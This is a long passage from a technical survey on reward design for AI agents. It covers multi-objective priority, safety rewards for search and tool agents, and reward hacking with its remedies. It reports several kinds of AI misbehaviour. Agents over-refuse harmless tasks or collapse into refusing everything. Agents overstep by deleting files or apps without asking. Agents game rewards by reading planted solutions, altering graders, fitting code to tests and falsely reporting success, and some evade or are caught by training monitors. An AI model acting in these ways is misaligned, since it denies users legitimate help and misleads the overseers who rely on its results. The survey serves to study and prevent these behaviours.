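Under strict priority, a secondary objective only breaks ties on the primary one. For single attempts, a small weight on the secondary objective can achieve this, such as the 0.3 that Fan and colleagues gave their judge.

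However, this does not give the success rate strict priority. A policy that is right 90% of the time and gets nothing from the judge averages 0.9. One that is right 70% of the time and always gets full marks averages 1.0, so training pushes the agent toward it. Designers would need to add a constraint on the success rate to protect it.

Normalisation can also put single attempts in the wrong order. Suppose the shop has two rewards, one for passing the database check and one for using few tool calls. Attempts A and B pass the check, and only D uses few calls, because the agent gave up early. The table compares the results of adding the two normalised advantages with equal weight and of using PAPO, Yuan and colleagues' method.

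| Rollout | Passes the check | Few tool calls | Advantages added | PAPO | PAPO after normalising again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes | no | +0.42 | +0.48 | +0.77 |
| C | no | no | −1.58 | −1.58 | −1.67 |
| D | no | yes | +0.73 | −0.06 | +0.13 |

Simple addition gives D the highest advantage, so the agent learns to give up quickly. Yuan and colleagues call this priority inversion. PAPO adds the two advantages if they have the same sign. If they conflict, it shrinks the primary one without letting it change sign:

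$$A = A_{\text{pri}}\left[1 - \tanh\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_{\text{aux}}|}{|A_{\text{pri}}|}\right)\right]$$

Tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the factor in brackets stays positive, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the secondary objective. Unlike a gate, PAPO distinguishes between C and D even though both failed.

The method then normalises the results within the group again. This preserves the order, so a failure can't rank above a success. But it can change the sign of an advantage, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, D's advantage ends up slightly above zero, so training still makes giving up a little more likely.

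They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, with a secondary reward for staying under 8,000 tokens, and on tasks where the model has to decide whether it needs a tool. The tool-cost reward was

$$R_{\text{aux}} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{N}{B+1}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of tool calls and $B$ is a budget of one or three calls, depending on the task. On a one-step task, an agent earns 1 for making no call, 0.5 for one call and nothing for two.

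| Training | Mathematics: correct | Within the length limit | Tool tasks: correct | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 56.7% | 84.2% | 1.40 |
| GRPO, rewards added | 51.0% | 81.2% | 87.7% | 0.33 |
| GDPO | 50.9% | 77.6% | 86.9% | 0.25 |
| PAPO | 59.9% | 87.6% | 89.9% | 0.33 |

PAPO gave the most correct answers in both settings. On the tool tasks it made no more calls than GRPO, so its extra accuracy did not come from using tools more often. GDPO again did no better than GRPO on the primary objective.

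PAPO's 9-point lead over GRPO in mathematics is less certain than it looks, because the average gives equal weight to six tests and one of them, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 questions. PAPO solved seven more of these than GRPO, which accounts for almost 4 of the 9 points. On the tool tasks, PAPO led GRPO by about 2 points.

The method still depends on which objective the designer makes primary. Yuan and colleagues also trained models that answer questions about images, with safety as the primary objective and helpfulness as the secondary one. They report that the models became safer and remained helpful, but this experiment did not test agents whose actions could break a rule partway through a task.

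## Do safety rewards make tool-using agents safer without making them useless?

An agent trained only to give correct answers gets no reward for refusing a harmful request. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects search agents by sending harmful requests to several language models, to the same models working as search agents, and to agents trained with PPO for correct answers alone. A judge model marked each response safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses on two collections of harmful requests, RRB and StrongREJECT.

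| Model | Test | Model alone | Untrained search agent | Agent trained for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | RRB | 29.8 | 39.8 | 51.4 |
| | StrongREJECT | 31.3 | 52.7 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | RRB | 16.2 | 29.1 | 32.4 |
| | StrongREJECT | 14.3 | 27.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | RRB | 10.5 | 11.8 | not trained |
| | StrongREJECT | 8.8 | 7.9 | not trained |
| Mistral-NeMo, 8 billion | RRB | 5.9 | 12.7 | not trained |
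| | StrongREJECT | 1.9 | 11.2 | not trained |

Zhan and colleagues describe the increase with search as up to twofold for untrained agents and up to threefold after training, but the results vary more than that. Search made almost no difference to the largest Qwen model, while the Mistral model's rate on StrongREJECT rose almost sixfold from a very low base. The largest increase after training was about 2.5 times.

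The training algorithm also mattered. The 7-billion-parameter agent trained with GRPO instead of PPO gave unsafe responses to 23.0% of the RRB requests and 20.0% of the StrongREJECT ones. These rates were lower than the untrained agent's but higher than those of the model alone. So training for correct answers doesn't always make a search agent more harmful, but here it didn't fully restore the refusals lost when the model was turned into an agent.

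### Why search weakens refusals

Zhan and colleagues suggest that harmful text enters an agent's context through its own searches. An agent asked how to kidnap someone may look up recent cases, perhaps to warn the user about the legal consequences, and then summarise results that describe how the crimes happened. In the experiments, agents that searched more gave more unsafe answers, especially after unsafe queries, and PPO training made agents search more often.

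However, blocking unsafe queries from the trained 7-billion-parameter agent lowered its rate on RRB only from 32.4% to 30.5%, and removing unsafe documents from the search results lowered it only to 31.7%. Harmful search results therefore seem to explain only a small part of the problem. Some requests probably lead to both unsafe queries and unsafe answers, which would be enough to produce the correlation.

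*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) gives two explanations for missed refusals that would apply even if the documents were harmless. The original request becomes less prominent as tool outputs accumulate, and the model focuses on reporting what the tools found instead of deciding whether to refuse. The study tested models that process images as well as text, and repeating the request and image just before the final response restored some of the refusals.

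### Scoring the answer and each search

Zhan and colleagues' method, also called SafeSearch, trains on a mixture of 79,168 ordinary questions and 12,204 risky requests. On an ordinary question, the agent earns 1 for an answer that exactly matches the reference. On a risky request, the reward is

$$R = 0.5\left(s + 0.01\sum_{t} 0.9^{\,t-1}\, v_t\right)$$

Here $s$ is −1.5 if the judge finds the response unsafe. If the response is safe, $s$ is a helpfulness score from 1 (a bare refusal) to 4 (a full answer), with intermediate scores for safety advice or useful alternatives. Each search query $t$ adds $v_t = 1$ if a judge finds it safe and $v_t = -3.5$ if not. Badly formatted responses lose points on both kinds of task.

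Ignoring the queries, an agent that tries to answer fully and stays safe with probability $q$ scores $4q - 1.5(1-q)$ on average. This is more than the 1 point for a bare refusal if $q$ is above about 45%, so the agent has a reason to look for a safe answer before it refuses.

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, including versions without some of the terms. WildTeaming is a set of harmful requests disguised with tricks such as role-play. OR-Bench contains harmless requests that look risky, so refusing them is usually a mistake.

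| Training | Unsafe, RRB | Unsafe, WildTeaming | Searched, RRB | Correct, HotpotQA | Refused, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 32.4% | 87.3% | 72.8% | 38.3% | 1.0% |
| SafeSearch | 2.2% | 1.9% | 21.8% | 39.8% | 12.1% |
| without query term | 8.9% | 3.6% | 41.9% | 37.7% | not reported |
| without helpfulness | 2.6% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 38.5% | 27.3% |
| without either | 3.0% | 0.3% | 15.3% | 37.0% | not reported |

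SafeSearch cut unsafe responses by more than 90% and left question answering about as good as before. Without the helpfulness score, every safe response earned the same 4 points, so a bare refusal earned as much as a helpful safe answer. The agent then refused more than twice as many OR-Bench requests.

The query term has a surprisingly large effect for its size. A first unsafe query subtracts only 0.035 from the sum in brackets, while one step of helpfulness adds 1. The training program attaches the query score to the query itself, which may help PPO learn from it. But the figures appear to average repeated tests of one trained agent, so another training run might give a smaller difference.

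The 90% figure also depends on the judge. Zhan and colleagues used the same judge, GPT-OSS-20B, for training and for these tests. When they used Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed with human labels more often, the reductions were 79% to 85%. On WildTeaming, Claude rated 15.7% of SafeSearch's responses unsafe, compared with 1.9% for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B also rated SafeSearch's safe responses to RRB and StrongREJECT as more helpful than those of the agent trained for correct answers, but Claude's ratings showed no such improvement.

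The smaller model improved less. After training, 48.9% of its responses on WildTeaming were still unsafe, down from 88.6%, even though the risky requests in training came from the same source. All the agents searched an old copy of Wikipedia, which contains far less dangerous material than the open web.

### Rules for harmless, sensitive and malicious requests

Agents that change files or send messages can do harm with a single tool call, whatever they write afterwards. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) label each training task and reward the behaviour that the label requires.

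| Situation | Behaviour that earns 1 point |
|---|---|
| Harmless request | Call a tool without asking for confirmation |
| Sensitive request, such as deleting files | Ask first, then act only if the user says yes |
| Malicious request | Refuse and call no tool |
| Malicious instructions in a tool's output | Alert the user and ask, then act only if the user says yes |

Anything else earns 0, and so does a formatting error. During training, a program answers the agent's requests for confirmation with a random yes or no, so the agent has to learn to follow either answer.

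On the researchers' own tests, a 7-billion-parameter model handled 99.9% of malicious requests correctly after this training, up from 0.9% before. But a 14-billion-parameter model trained only on users' requests became much more vulnerable to malicious tool outputs, a threat missing from its training. Its attack rate on InjecAgent, a public benchmark of such outputs, rose from 12.4% to 51.4%. Training on both kinds of threat brought it down to 3.0%.

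Sha and colleagues conclude that their agents remain useful, but their results only partly support this. On their own set of harmless tasks, both models' scores rose above 90%. On the live part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public test of ordinary tool use, the smaller model fell from 75.2% to 54.7% and the larger one from 74.8% to 42.2%. The agents may have learned to act correctly on tasks like those in training and become worse at calling tools elsewhere.

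### Four scores for each attempt

Under the rule-based reward, an agent that fails in one respect often earns as little as one that fails in every respect. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores four dimensions separately: safe use of tools, safe arguments (the values the agent passes to a tool), a safe final response, and helpfulness. GPT-5.1 writes the tasks and a rubric for each. Unlike the rubrics described earlier, these consist almost entirely of checks a program can run, such as whether the agent called a forbidden tool or exceeded a spending limit. Only the check for refusals uses a model.

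If $p_i$ is the weighted share of criteria that the agent meets in dimension $i$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(2p_i - 1)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

so it runs from −1 to 1. The weights are fixed for each type of task.

| Task | Tool use | Arguments | Response | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sensitive | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Harmless | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

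An attempt that never finishes gets −0.5 instead. An attempt whose final response has no reasoning loses 0.6, because a policy could otherwise learn to drop its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria. The penalty for not finishing has a weakness, because an agent on course to fail every criterion would score −1 if it finished but −0.5 if it ran out of tokens.

The exchange in the running example is a sensitive request. Suppose its rubric has one criterion per dimension: the agent makes no exchange before the customer says yes, enters no wrong value in the order, includes no forbidden content in the message, and makes the right exchange.

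| Rollout | Reward by Sha and colleagues' rule | Advantage | Reward by the four dimensions | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks, makes the right exchange | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.49 |
| B: makes the right exchange without asking | 0 | −1 | 0.41 | −0.08 |
| C: orders the wrong colour, reports success | 1 | +1 | −0.06 | −1.33 |
| D: finds nothing, reports that honestly | 0 | −1 | 0.41 | −0.08 |

The rule reinforces C because the agent asked and then acted after getting a yes. It discourages D, where the agent had nothing to ask about. With four dimensions, C ranks last because of the wrong colour, even though a simple pattern check doesn't detect that its message is false.

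Loye and colleagues trained three models with GRPO and compared the RUBAS reward with an adapted version of Sha and colleagues' rules and with a guard model that judges only whether the final response is safe. They also trained models with DPO on the best and worst of 12 attempts at each task, as ranked by RUBAS. In the table, average risk combines four safety benchmarks (lower is better), and the BFCL score measures function calling (higher is better).

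| Training | Qwen3-8B: risk | BFCL | Qwen3-14B: risk | BFCL | GLM-4.7-Flash: risk | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 83.7 | 54.8 | 85.3 | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| Rules | 24.2 | 80.8 | 26.4 | 81.2 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| Guard model | 26.0 | 79.2 | 27.7 | 82.3 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| DPO | 37.6 | 60.7 | 11.8 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| RUBAS | 15.9 | 79.5 | 24.8 | 82.5 | 28.2 | 71.0 |

On Qwen3-8B, RUBAS was clearly safer than the alternatives but lost about four points on function calling. On Qwen3-14B, its lead over the rules was only 1.6 points, and malicious instructions in the user's prompt still succeeded in 78% of cases.

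On GLM-4.7-Flash, the models trained with rules, the guard model or DPO collapsed, mostly producing repetitive text or failing to call tools. The same thing happened in two further training runs of each. Yet all three collapsed models had lower average risk than RUBAS, and one of them had the lowest risk in the whole table.

### Why refusing everything can win

If a scorer treats every refusal as safe, an agent can get a perfect safety score by refusing every request. The guard-model reward allows this because it doesn't score whether the agent does the task. The rules require tool calls on harmless tasks, but the training data contain 2,000 harmful tasks, 235 sensitive ones and only 118 harmless ones. An agent that always refused would earn the full reward on the harmful tasks, which make up 85% of the total.

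GRPO offers some protection against over-refusal, because on a harmless task an attempt that calls a tool gets a positive advantage if the other attempts refuse. But once the agent refuses every time, there is no gradient to undo the habit. This may have contributed to the collapse on GLM-4.7-Flash, though Loye and colleagues did not establish the cause. Guard-model training lowered the Qwen models' function calling by only 3 to 4.5 points, so they remained far from refusing every time.

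Removing individual dimensions from RUBAS on Qwen3-8B suggests the same conflict between safety and usefulness. Dropping the score for arguments raised safety by 6.2 points but lowered function calling by 3.8. Without the helpfulness score, function calling fell by 2.1 points and safety rose slightly.

One remedy is to reward safe help more than refusal. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), a safe response to a sensitive prompt receives 0.5, plus 1.0 if it complies with the request, so a safe refusal receives a third as much as safe help. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) instead gives the model's reasoning and its final answer different rewards, so that the model can think through a risky request without being pushed to refuse immediately.

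Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, make refusal one of the agent's tools and base rewards on comparisons between its attempts instead of fixed scores. The agent makes four attempts at each task, and a judge model compares every pair. An attempt earns 1 point for each comparison it wins and 0.5 for each tie. The judge can rank an attempt in which the agent refuses at once above one in which it follows a malicious instruction for several steps before refusing.

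They tested the agents on AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with similar harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused: before | after | Harmless tasks refused: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 87% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 89% | 13% | 23% |
| Phi-4 | 94% | 88% | 43% | 19% |

Qwen2.5-7B became safer with little loss of usefulness. Qwen3-4B refused slightly more harmful tasks and many more harmless ones. Phi-4, which had refused too much, became far more useful but less safe, and direct injection attacks on it succeeded 28% of the time, up from 19%. The same reward thus moved models in different directions, depending on how cautious they were to begin with.

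Evaluations need to measure over-refusal separately, because a safety score alone counts it as success and a task score alone doesn't distinguish it from an inability to do the task. The safety verifier in *SafeWork-R1* (2025) has a separate label for unnecessary refusals. *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports task success, forbidden side effects and over-refusal separately, and counts a failure as over-refusal only if the transcript shows that the agent misjudged what was safe or permitted.

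### Staying within bounds on harmless tasks

Most of the safety tests above involve malicious users or tool outputs. In ordinary work, an agent may also do more than the user wanted. The RUBAS results provide little evidence about this problem. The training conversations had at most four turns, and Loye and colleagues did not test how often their agents refuse legitimate requests that look risky.

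One of their examples shows why such a test would be useful. A user asks a phone agent to clear unnecessary files and apps. Agents trained in several other ways deleted two apps, one of them a banking app, without asking. The RUBAS agent asked which apps to remove, and Loye and colleagues credit it with recognising the risk. But its written reasoning doesn't mention risk. The reason it gives for asking is that no tool could show the apps' sizes, although the search tool that the other agents used would have done so. Asking was right here, but the example is weak evidence that the agent had learned when to ask.

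Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured this kind of overreach on 500 harmless tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish and the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four coding agents deleted the passwords, and all three would pass an ordinary check that the rubbish is gone.

The results depended heavily on the instructions. Claude Code never overstepped in the paired tests when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs without that text. A safety reward could therefore look effective when the training tasks state their limits, even if the agent hasn't learned to infer limits that users leave unstated.

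The rate also depended on the software around the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it ranged from 1.1% in a system that asks before continuing to 27.7% in a more permissive one. Developers can therefore prevent much of this behaviour without changing the training reward.

More capable agents don't have to overreach more. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) gave agents 30 security-testing tasks whose goal they could reach only by breaking the stated limits. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.6 on ability, measured without limits, and 35.6 points higher on respecting the limits. The study compared two finished models on a small set of tasks, so it can't show which part of their training made the difference.

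However, asking for confirmation can make agents less useful. In an experiment from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, instructing three models to confirm changes cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% but lowered task success by 13 to 17 percentage points. A reward based only on success would therefore train agents not to ask. Suppose an agent makes unauthorised changes in 13% of its attempts, and asking reduces them by 60% while lowering success by 15 percentage points. Asking then earns more reward only if the penalty for each violation is more than about 1.9 times the reward for completing a task. Training could reduce the loss of success if the agent learned which changes need confirmation and made the rest without asking.

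## How do agents obtain reward without doing the task, and what reduces it?

A test suite is harder to game than a judge model or a hurried human rater, but an agent can still pass the tests without doing the task. It can write code that handles only the tested cases, find the expected answers in its workspace, alter the grading program, or look up a published solution.

Training reinforces such an attempt as strongly as an honest one. Suppose we add a fifth rollout, E, to the four in the shop example. E finds a file containing the correct final order, copies it into the database and passes the check. Three of the five attempts now pass, so A, B and E each get an advantage of +0.82, while C and D get −1.22. As with a judge's rare errors, the danger is greatest on tasks the agent can't yet do, because a copied solution may be the only attempt in its group that passes.

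### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a formal definition. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

where $J$ is a policy's average reward. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress but makes the results worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

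One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable as long as the robot cleans a fixed set of rooms. Whenever this proxy gives more reward for one set than another, that set is worth at least as much to the owner.

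That guarantee disappears if the robot can act at random, as language models do. Cleaning the attic half the time and otherwise doing nothing earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns nothing from the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it is trivial, giving every policy the same average, or if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. A trivial proxy teaches nothing, so a useful one has to reproduce the entire true ranking. The argument is simplest for agents that can pick a policy at random before they start:

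1. Suppose a proxy is unhackable and neither reward is trivial. Then one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both.
2. Mix them by following the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, both averages rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum.
3. Any other policy $\pi$ has the same true reward as the mixture at some $\lambda = \alpha$, and the same proxy reward as the mixture at some $\lambda = \beta$.
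4. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, take the mixture halfway between them. One reward ranks it above $\pi$ and the other ranks it below, so the proxy is hackable after all. Hence $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and the two rankings are the same.

The theorem also covers smaller sets of policies, provided that the set contains a policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. The policies within a given KL divergence of a reference model normally form such a set, so keeping the agent near its starting point doesn't make an imperfect proxy unhackable.

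It can still limit the damage. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in its average to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 allows a loss of at most 0.1. At a divergence of 2, the bound reaches 1, the reward's full range, so it no longer limits the loss. Agents easily reach that divergence because it adds up over a trajectory, and 10,000 tokens at an average of 0.0002 per token are enough.

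A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never move between those two policies. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that training will find a harmful policy, and Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. How often agents hack their proxies has to be measured.

### Weak environments and shortcuts that agents look for

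Some shortcuts exist because the environment is badly built, while others depend on what the agent searches for and may appear only as it improves. *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026) separates the two in an analysis of attempts by Qwen-Turbo, an Alibaba model, at software tasks taken from public projects. The Qwen Team had already removed later versions of the code from the projects' histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. An automated reviewer then labelled what the agent had done.

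| Behaviour | Share of trajectories | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All trajectories | 100% | 59.99% |
| *Weaknesses of the environment:* | | |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Writing the patch with the evaluator in mind | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Altering the expected test results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Altering the grading software | 8.25% | 41.47% |
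| *Shortcuts the agent looked for:* | | |
| Retrieving a solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |

Attempts that exploited a weakness in the environment passed less often than average. The team conclude that cleaning up the environments had reduced the reward from these exploits. But agents may turn to exploits mainly when they are stuck, in which case these attempts would have low pass rates even if the exploits helped.

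Attempts that retrieved a solution had a pass rate 12 percentage points above average. They were rare and made up only about 5% of all passes in this sample. Training can quickly make retrieval more common, since each successful retrieval makes the next one more likely.

If the tests are weak, an agent can earn reward for a wrong patch even without looking for a shortcut. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models try to write patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that passed the tests without solving the problem. The models saw the tests and part of the correct fix. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the correct fix on the same extra inputs.

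With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct fix. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported 28.6%, but three of the 14 tasks it counted had passed only with the correct fix itself. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised the rate to 57.8%, or 32.0% when it couldn't see any of the fix, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The rate also includes some harmless differences. Only 8.2% of tasks for the older attacker and 21.8% for the newer one accepted a patch that differed on a case the task description mentions.

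Wrong patches also reach training data. Rajan checked 873 trajectories that other researchers had used to train a coding agent, all chosen because they passed their tests. A reviewing model classified 6.9% as wrong fixes, and the share was between 6.4% and 10.5% in two other reviews. In a second public training set, the figure was 5.4%. No person labelled these cases. In a third set, seven of the nine wrong fixes were incomplete or broke something else, which can happen without an attempt to exploit the tests.

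Agents submit fewer wrong patches than the tests would accept. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, a single round of attacks showed that at least 9 of 112 tasks accepted a wrong patch. But of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, Rajan's reviewers found that at least 12 (0.9%) were wrong.

### How often current agents take a shortcut

Researchers can measure shortcuts without relying on a judge by planting them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) placed a folder with the solution and the tests in the agent's workspace for each of 89 command-line tasks. Software recorded every access to these files. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each agent opened or changed them, under each type of instruction about shortcuts.

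| Model | Nothing | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using an information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

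The general warning is the realistic case, because designers can't name a weakness they don't know about. This warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate went up. The increase may be chance, since each figure comes from fewer than 90 runs, but Gemini clearly didn't respond to the vaguer warnings as the other models did.

Some of the recorded accesses are less troubling than others. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. Other agents copied the solution even after a warning. The benchmark counts both kinds of access. It doesn't detect shortcuts that the researchers didn't plant.

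How often an agent takes one kind of shortcut is also a poor predictor of how often it takes another. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on two other benchmarks. The models took the shortcut in 78% to 100% of tasks on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, but in at most 2% on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four on the planted folder but the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

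*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, May 2026) planted shortcuts in text games. Twelve models used them in 17.2% of trajectories on average, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution, but it exploited a planted programming error in 28% of its trajectories. Most models cheated more as the games got harder. When three of the models played ten word games in a row and remembered the earlier ones, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

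Shortcuts distort evaluations just as they distort training. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It detected more cheating, including attempts to extract hidden tests and expected answers, than with any other public model it had tested using the same software. The measured time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

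| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved some tasks without cheating, while excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. Developers who detect a shortcut during training must also choose whether to score the attempt as a failure or exclude it, and their choice affects what the agent learns as well as the estimate of its ability.

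### Closing gaps before training

The most direct remedy is to make the shortcut fail. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) shows how to do this for a benchmark of long software projects. The benchmark's verifier runs in a separate container on a copy of the agent's work. It rebuilds the program from its source code, and the program runs without permission to read the expected outputs or change the score. Most graded cases are hidden, and where public test suites exist, the verifier adds altered versions of the tests whose answers the agent has never seen.

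Zeng and colleagues also attacked their own verifiers, and several attacks earned full credit before they fixed the weaknesses. One submission stored its earlier answers, so it appeared to speed up a function five times as much as the reference solution did. The verifier now changes the inputs on every timed call. Zeng and colleagues didn't train an agent on these tasks, so their work shows how to block known attacks but not how much blocking them improves training.

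*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) automates the process. The method isolates the grader, then has one model look for exploits while another repairs them. Each repair must still let legitimate solutions pass. According to Rajan, this reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate at attacking Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.9% to 12.1%. The repair models were weaker than the attacker, which is encouraging, but an agent that makes thousands of attempts in training could still find the remaining exploits.

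Repairs to a test suite can introduce new errors. When Rajan had a model write tests to block known wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests that ran properly also rejected the correct fix, so training on them would have penalized correct solutions. In one version of the procedure, a judge model rated seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. A later version that checked each test by running it produced valid tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches.

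Fixing tasks by hand has limits too. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark. In a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, Rajan still found 23 on which wrong patches passed.

### A monitor that penalises shortcuts

The Qwen Team argue in *The Verification Horizon* that no initial clean-up can anticipate every shortcut, so they added a monitor during training. It works as follows:

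1. The training program records the agent's commands, network use, opened and edited files, and final patch.
2. The monitor compares this record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening a page that reveals the original fix.
3. A match lowers the reward for the tokens involved.
4. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads new trajectories, especially passing ones, and adds any recurring shortcut to the list.

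The team used three versions of SWE-bench to compare models trained with and without the monitor. A clean pass is one that didn't trigger the monitor. The last row is the total of clean passes and passes that triggered it.

| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed with a shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed cleanly | 40.22% | 60.53% |
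| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points while clean passes rose by 20. A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor.

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the measures depend on the same monitor that was used in training. If the agent learned a shortcut that the monitor doesn't recognise, passes that use it count as clean. The reviewing agent reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. An independent monitor, or people reading a sample of the clean passes, would give a better estimate. The measures may also understate the ability of the model trained without the monitor, which gets no credit for tasks it passed with a shortcut, though it might have solved some of them honestly. The 20-point rise is therefore clearer evidence of a change in behaviour than of a gain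 in ability.

Like the gates described earlier, a monitor that cancels the reward has to catch enough violations, and how many is enough depends on the task. If an uncaught shortcut always passes, honest work that succeeds with probability $p$ earns more on average only when the monitor catches a share of shortcuts above $1-p$. This threshold is 40% on a task the agent solves 60% of the time and 95% on one it solves 5% of the time. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that including easier problems in training can reduce reward hacking, which fits this calculation.

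### Comparing the remedies

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies in the same setting. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 8,000 honest attempts and 3,000 that used shortcuts, so it had already learned to take shortcuts before reinforcement learning began. They then trained it with GRPO on 256 software projects with deliberate weaknesses. They counted an attempt as a shortcut if it passed the visible tests but failed a separate check of correctness.

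| Remedy | Shortcuts during training | Shortcuts on new tasks | New tasks solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.90% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| KL penalty | 30.50% | 79.4% | 22.5% |
| Penalty, monitor reads reasoning and code | 39.55% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty, monitor reads only code | 0.25% | 0.0% | 39.2% |
| Penalty, based on running the code | 0.14% | 0.0% | 38.3% |
| Drop tasks with detected shortcuts | 44.62% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
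| Ignore attempts with detected shortcuts | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Repair the environment | 0.06% | 0.0% | 46.7% |

The untrained model solved 24.2% of the new tasks and took no shortcuts. Training without a remedy produced an agent that cheated on most new tasks with similar weaknesses and was no better at solving them.

The KL penalty delayed the rise in shortcuts by about 11 training steps but didn't prevent it, which is consistent with the theorem. Dropping tasks failed because almost every task eventually produced a detected shortcut, leaving only five of the 256 after 55 steps. The Qwen Team's filter, described earlier, instead removed faulty tasks before training.

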